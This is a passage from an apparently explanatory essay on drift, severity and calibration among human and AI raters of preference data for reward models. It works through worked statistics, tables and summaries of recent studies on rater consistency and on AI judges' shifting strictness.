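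OpenAI used similar methods for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a screening test, an onboarding process, detailed instructions and a shared chat room. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a group that had produced none of it.

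Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe how teams filter raters, and give few details about meetings or drift. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. In an experiment for *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), each annotator completed nine comparisons, two of which were seeded.

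A seeded pair is a weaker check on a rater than a seeded essay because a guess is right half the time. Someone guessing would get two seeded pairs right 25 percent of the time, while a rater with 80 percent accuracy would do so only 64 percent of the time. Florida's test requires seven correct essays out of ten, and someone guessing among six possible scores would pass about 3 times in 10,000. If the test used pairs instead, a guesser would pass 17 percent of the time.

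*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) compares checking annotators against experts with checking them against their own repeated labels. Self-checks need no experts, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass them.

OpenTrain's *What Drives Agreement In LLM Evaluations* (2025) recommends calibration sessions every day or two during a pilot, then weekly half-hour sessions, and monthly ones in long projects to prevent drift. It also recommends anchor examples for every point on a scale and seeded items in 5 to 10 percent of the work. The guide is based on what OpenTrain calls practical experience and cites no study or data for these figures. OpenTrain sells access to evaluators, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

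One of its recommendations, adding the group's agreed ratings to the seeded set after each session, could hide shared drift. If the group has drifted, the new reference scores will have drifted too, as could happen with the morning sets in Massachusetts.

### Why severity cancels

In the Rasch model for essays, a rater's severity lowers the apparent quality of everything that person reads. When the same rater compares two answers, the severity drops out:

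(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity) = quality of A − quality of B

The Bradley–Terry model, the usual basis for reward models, turns this difference into a probability:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality of A − quality of B))

If answer A has a quality of 3.0 and answer B has a quality of 2.5, the model predicts that 62 percent of choices will favor A. A harsh rater who takes a point off both answers scores them 2.0 and 1.5, and the prediction is the same.

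Severity matters again if raters can answer "both are bad" or also score each answer separately. Severity also doesn't cancel out if a rater is harsh about only one kind of fault. A rater who is unusually strict about factual errors will mark down the answer with more errors, and so gives accuracy more weight.

Suppose answer A leads by 2 points on helpfulness and B leads by 1.5 on caution. With equal weights, A's overall lead is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.25, and raters choose A 56 percent of the time. If raters later weight helpfulness at 0.4 and caution at 0.6, A trails by 0.1 and wins about 48 percent of the time. The majority now prefers B, even though the answers, the guideline and every rater's general strictness are the same.

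Written instructions often leave room for such a shift. Stiennon and colleagues' guideline listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: how well it captured the post, clarity, accuracy, purpose, brevity and style. They told labelers that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions" and that they would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback. For training data, the InstructGPT team told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. A later change to such a rule would count as a new guideline rather than as drift.

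### What anchor pairs would have to test

An anchor pair can't reveal a change in weights if one answer is better in every respect. If A leads by 2 points on both helpfulness and caution, raters choose it 88 percent of the time under either set of weights. Seeded pairs usually have a clear winner because the team needs a correct answer to check against, so they work well for catching careless raters but poorly for detecting a change in what careful raters value.

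To measure how much weight each criterion gets, a team needs pairs in which one response is better on one criterion and worse on another, with gaps that vary in size across pairs. In the table, A always leads by 2 points on helpfulness.

| B's lead on caution | Choices for A, equal weights | Choices for A, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 56% | 48% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 40% |
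| 2.5 | 44% | 33% |
| 3.0 | 38% | 27% |

The team splits evenly when B leads on caution by 2.0 with equal weights, or by about 1.3 after the change. The team could track the lead that produces an even split over time to see how much helpfulness its raters would give up for caution.

Neither choice is wrong for such a pair, so the reference is the share of raters who chose A when the team set its standard. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 56 to 48 percent, a team would need about 510 independent labels each time it measures the share. A hundred raters could supply roughly that many by labeling five such pairs each.

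The team would still need some pairs in which one answer is better on both criteria. If raters became careless and the apparent gap between any two answers halved, the share choosing A in the example would fall from 56 to 53 percent, which could be mistaken for a small change in weights. In the pairs with a clear winner, the share choosing the better answer would fall from 88 to 73 percent, whereas a change in weights alone would leave it at 88. Each pair should also appear in both orders, so that a growing habit of picking the first answer doesn't look like a change in values.

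### Correcting separate scores

When raters score AI answers one at a time, a rater's severity doesn't cancel out. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analyzed 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, who used a 1-to-7 scale to score summaries of news articles on four qualities. On the 371 summaries with at least two raters, agreement measured by weighted kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. Many scores were 7s, which lowers kappa even when raters often agree. On factual accuracy, raters gave exactly the same score 69 percent of the time.

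Correcting for rater effects changed the ranking of the models. The T5 model had the highest average raw score among the AI systems. After the correction, two models trained on human preferences ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked better or worse because of who rated them.

Their design makes this explanation less certain. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a harsh rater would have lowered all 19 scores, and the comparison between systems should have stayed fairly even. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model for each system because they could not estimate a joint one. Separate models don't automatically share a scale, which could explain part of the new ranking.

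Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater, and raters scored only four qualities, which is few for this kind of model. The data are scores for individual summaries from a single project, so they provide no evidence about pairwise choices or drift.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested a correction on a larger group, 1,394 people who had scored AI answers from 0 to 100 for a public dataset called PRISM. A reward model first predicts how good each answer is. The method then estimates an offset and a slope for each person. The offset is how high the person's scores start, and the slope is how much they rise as the predicted quality rises.

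A person may have little data, so the method moves both estimates toward the group average. The person's own estimate gets a weight of τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between people and V is the error variance of that estimate. For example, if someone's offset is estimated at 12 points above average, τ² is 100 and V is 50, the weight is two-thirds and the method uses 8 points instead.

This reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58 percent, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The reduction was 9.66 percent on a set of harm ratings but only 1.2 percent on another dataset. With some other reward models, it made predictions worse. Even in the main test, the remaining error was large, so differences in how people use the scale explain only a small part of the variation.

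The reward model picked the answer that a person preferred 68.34 percent of the time, with or without the correction. Raj shows that the correction could not have changed this figure, because adding the same offset to two scores, or multiplying both by the same positive slope, can't change which is higher. The correction can still affect training methods that use the size of the gap between two scores, since that gap depends on the slope.

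Raj's method gives each person one offset and one slope for the whole dataset. The severity corrections that Harik and colleagues studied stopped being valid within months, but nobody seems to have tested how long Raj's offsets and slopes stay valid.

### Raters who judge the same pair twice

The direct way to look for drift is to show people the same pairs again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports such a test. Participants compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that drew on personal information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants returned and judged 75 stored pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

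Raters preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The scale also allowed "about the same," and switching to that option seems to have counted as not repeating the choice, so raters reversed their preference in at most 32 percent of cases.

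Raters can show low agreement with their own choices from three days earlier even if their standards have not changed. A rater with an 80 percent chance of picking the answer she generally favors, independently on each occasion, will repeat her choice 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). To separate drift from this ordinary noise, researchers would have to repeat some pairs soon after the first judgment and others weeks later. Consistency of 68 percent at both intervals would show no sign of drift.

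Experts comparing answers to scientific questions appear steadier. *SciArena* (2025) drew 400 comparisons from four disciplines, had annotators judge their own earlier examples again after at least two weeks, and reports that their preferences remained stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators also gave stable ratings when they saw the same two answers again after a long delay and in reverse order, but they were rating similarity rather than quality.

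Annotators show signs of change over time in sentiment labeling, a related task. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labeled texts in seven batches. In later batches, their kappa fell and they more often gave the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three annotators.

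The paper treats long runs of the same label as a sign of inattentive labeling, but a different mix of texts could also produce them. With three equally common labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels. If one label makes up 60 percent of the batch and the others 20 percent each, the average rises to 1.8. Rescoring some texts from the first batch would show whether the annotators or the texts had changed.

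Stiennon and colleagues, who named the problem "labeler drift" in 2020, come closest to providing a long series of measurements. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and summaries written by people. They found that the rate at which labelers preferred one source to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise.

They published no figures for this check, and it could have missed a moderate change. If a batch contained 200 such comparisons and labelers preferred the human summaries 70 percent of the time, the difference between two batches would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so a real shift of 5 points would be hard to detect. The check apparently used fixed sources rather than fixed pairs. It could reveal a change in how labelers weighted criteria only if the two sources differed on those criteria, and a constant preference rate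 doesn't rule out divergence.

No published study appears to have tracked how preference raters label the same pairs over months. We therefore have no measured rate of drift for preference labels, and no evidence on how long the effects of a calibration session last.

Inconsistent raters can still affect the labels a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analyzed PRISM and the harm ratings that Raj also used. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing them should have changed the averages much less if their errors had been random and balanced, so these raters seem to have leaned in one direction.

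This doesn't prove that the remaining labels were better. Removing raters also changes whose views the data contain, and losing a few of them can reverse a close vote. When Stiennon and colleagues left out labelers who agreed less with the researchers, their reward model did not become more accurate. But they filtered by agreement with others, and a rater can be consistent while disagreeing with everyone else.

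### A shift shared by the whole team

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressing work could shift a whole team's preferences in the same direction. Raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, even when another answer would help the user more.

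In their model, the average preference moves by f × δ, where f is the share of labels that raters produce under strain and δ is how much strain changes their probability of choosing the comforting answer. If 20 percent of labels come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose that answer, its overall share rises by 3 points, for example from 50 to 53 percent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

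Training can enlarge the effect. A rise from 50 to 53 percent gives the comforting answer a lead of 0.12 in the reward model. In an idealized version of training, this multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives that answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty is weak, at λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

The judgments of raters who share an employer and see the same upsetting material may also shift together, so a large team provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the team provides only about as much evidence as 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

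The hypothesis remains untested. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that direct evidence from preference raters is limited. They propose an audit of how chatbots respond to distressed users, but a warm style could also be a deliberate choice by the company. Their most direct prediction is that raters prefer validating answers more as they see more disturbing content. Testing this requires records of what each rater saw and when, which only the companies hold.

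Even with those records, a rise in how often raters prefer the comforting response wouldn't be enough to show that exposure to upsetting material had changed their judgment. Later batches might contain more prompts from people in distress, for whom comfort is the better response. The company would have to give the same pairs of responses to raters with different amounts of exposure, ideally after assigning the upsetting work at random.

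### AI judges as a fixed reference

An AI judge doesn't get tired or pick up habits from colleagues, so a team might use one as a fixed standard for its raters. This could work if the judge stays the same. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested that assumption by having 12 AI models score 977 Portuguese essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000 and 1,400 English essays on other scales.

On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. All 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from .47 to .56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation would not have noticed the gap. On the English essays, the AI judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of the scale, while two trained human raters' averages differed by about 1 percent. A range across 11 judges will naturally be wider than a gap between two people,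 but the AI judges still varied at least seven times as much by a measure that allows for this.

Severity also changed whenever Sunkavalli replaced a model with a newer one.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 |
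| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | .50 to .53 |

A team that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through a project would have seen scores fall by 133 points with no change in the essays. Rescoring 20 fixed essays with both versions would reliably have caught four of the five shifts. Catching the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. This check requires access to the old version or its saved scores, and one provider withdrew a judge during the study. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made the results more stable but did not remove the judge's bias.

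A uniform change in an AI judge's severity would not alter its preference labels, because it would shift both responses' scores equally, as with human raters. Sunkavalli's correlations barely changed, which fits a change mainly in strictness. But two versions of a judge can correlate equally well with human scores and still rank many essays differently, so a team that uses an AI judge for comparisons should run both versions on the same pairs and count how many winners change.

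AI judges can also be strict about some criteria and lenient about others. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models rate social media comments using a questionnaire whose scale came from human ratings. All nine were more likely than the median person to find signs of hate in a comment. Relative to this general tendency, they were especially likely to apply the overall label "hate speech," but mostly less likely to label a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide.

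Reversing the order of the questions made most of the models less likely to flag comments, and the effect was statistically significant for four of them. The models were also more likely than expected to flag comments about Muslims and generally less likely than expected to flag comments about gay people. When a rater compares two answers on the same subject, a bias tied to that subject would largely cancel out, but strictness about one criterion would not, because the answers may differ on that criterion.

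AI judges and people also find different cases hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small AI models with eight human raters on 1,600 summaries. The models' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of .37 with the human raters' estimates. The researchers also measured how far the ratings strayed from a Rasch model's predictions, as a sign that a summary was hard to judge. On that measure, the correlation was only .15.

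Checking whether a summary was consistent with its source was hard for the AI judges in 75 percent of cases and for people in 51 percent. Rating coherence was hard for the AI judges in 35 percent of cases and for people in 57 percent. When the researchers kept only the larger AI judges and the expert human raters, agreement on quality was much higher, at .69, but agreement on which cases were hard was still weak. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current judges.

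An AI judge can reveal drift even if some of its judgments are wrong, as long as it stays constant. If a frozen model agreed with the team on 75 percent of pairs in March and 65 percent in June, the raters may have drifted. But if the pairs were ordinary work, the June set may also have included new kinds of answers that the model judges badly. A team can rule that out by giving raters the same pairs in both months, but it can then compare their new choices directly with their old ones and has little need for the AI judge.

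### Disagreement that calibration would erase

OpenTrain's guide begins by stating that if two evaluators disagree about an answer, at least one is wrong or the rubric is unclear. With preference labels, evaluators may also disagree because they want different things.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives evidence of this from surveys of 3,000 adults in each of five countries. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as for personal advice or a blog post headline. The answers expressed different values, with some more traditional and others more secular, for example. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was similar across countries. Calibrating raters separately in each country would therefore still remove most of the variation. However, the researchers picked answers with contrasting values, so the surveys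 don't show how often values decide an ordinary comparison.

Suppose 60 percent of users prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one. Labels from a representative group would give the short answer a lead of 0.41 in a Bradley–Terry model. If a calibration meeting taught raters that the short answer is correct, and 95 percent then chose it, the lead would be 2.94. Agreement between pairs of raters would rise from 52 to about 90 percent, and the reward model would predict a nearly unanimous preference on a matter of taste.

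Ghafouri and colleagues separate real preferences from three things that can look like them. Some raters have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. Others form a view on the spot, which a different wording or order might change. Others have a stable preference but understand the question differently. For example, one rater might take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

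Showing raters the same pair again later can reveal those who have no stable opinion, and changing the wording or order can reveal those whose views depend on presentation. Neither test will identify raters who consistently use different meanings of "helpful." To find them, a team could ask which answer is more informative and which is more supportive. Raters who agree on both questions but still choose different winners are probably weighing the two qualities differently. If the guideline specifies which quality should count for more, the team can calibrate the raters to it. Otherwise, the disagreement is information about what people want.

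Some preferences have no outside reference. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were judging answers to their own questions, so no expert could say which answer they should have preferred. An AI judge that saw the same personal information matched their clear preferences only 60 percent of the time, and automatic evaluators favored the personalized answers much more often than the participants did. Calibrating these people to an AI judge would have replaced their preferences with the judge's.

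Stiennon and colleagues used their own choices as the standard for judging summaries, where they thought it was fairly clear what makes a summary good. They wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate standard for tasks where people may disagree about the right behavior, and that people from the affected groups should help define good behavior for those tasks and work as labelers.
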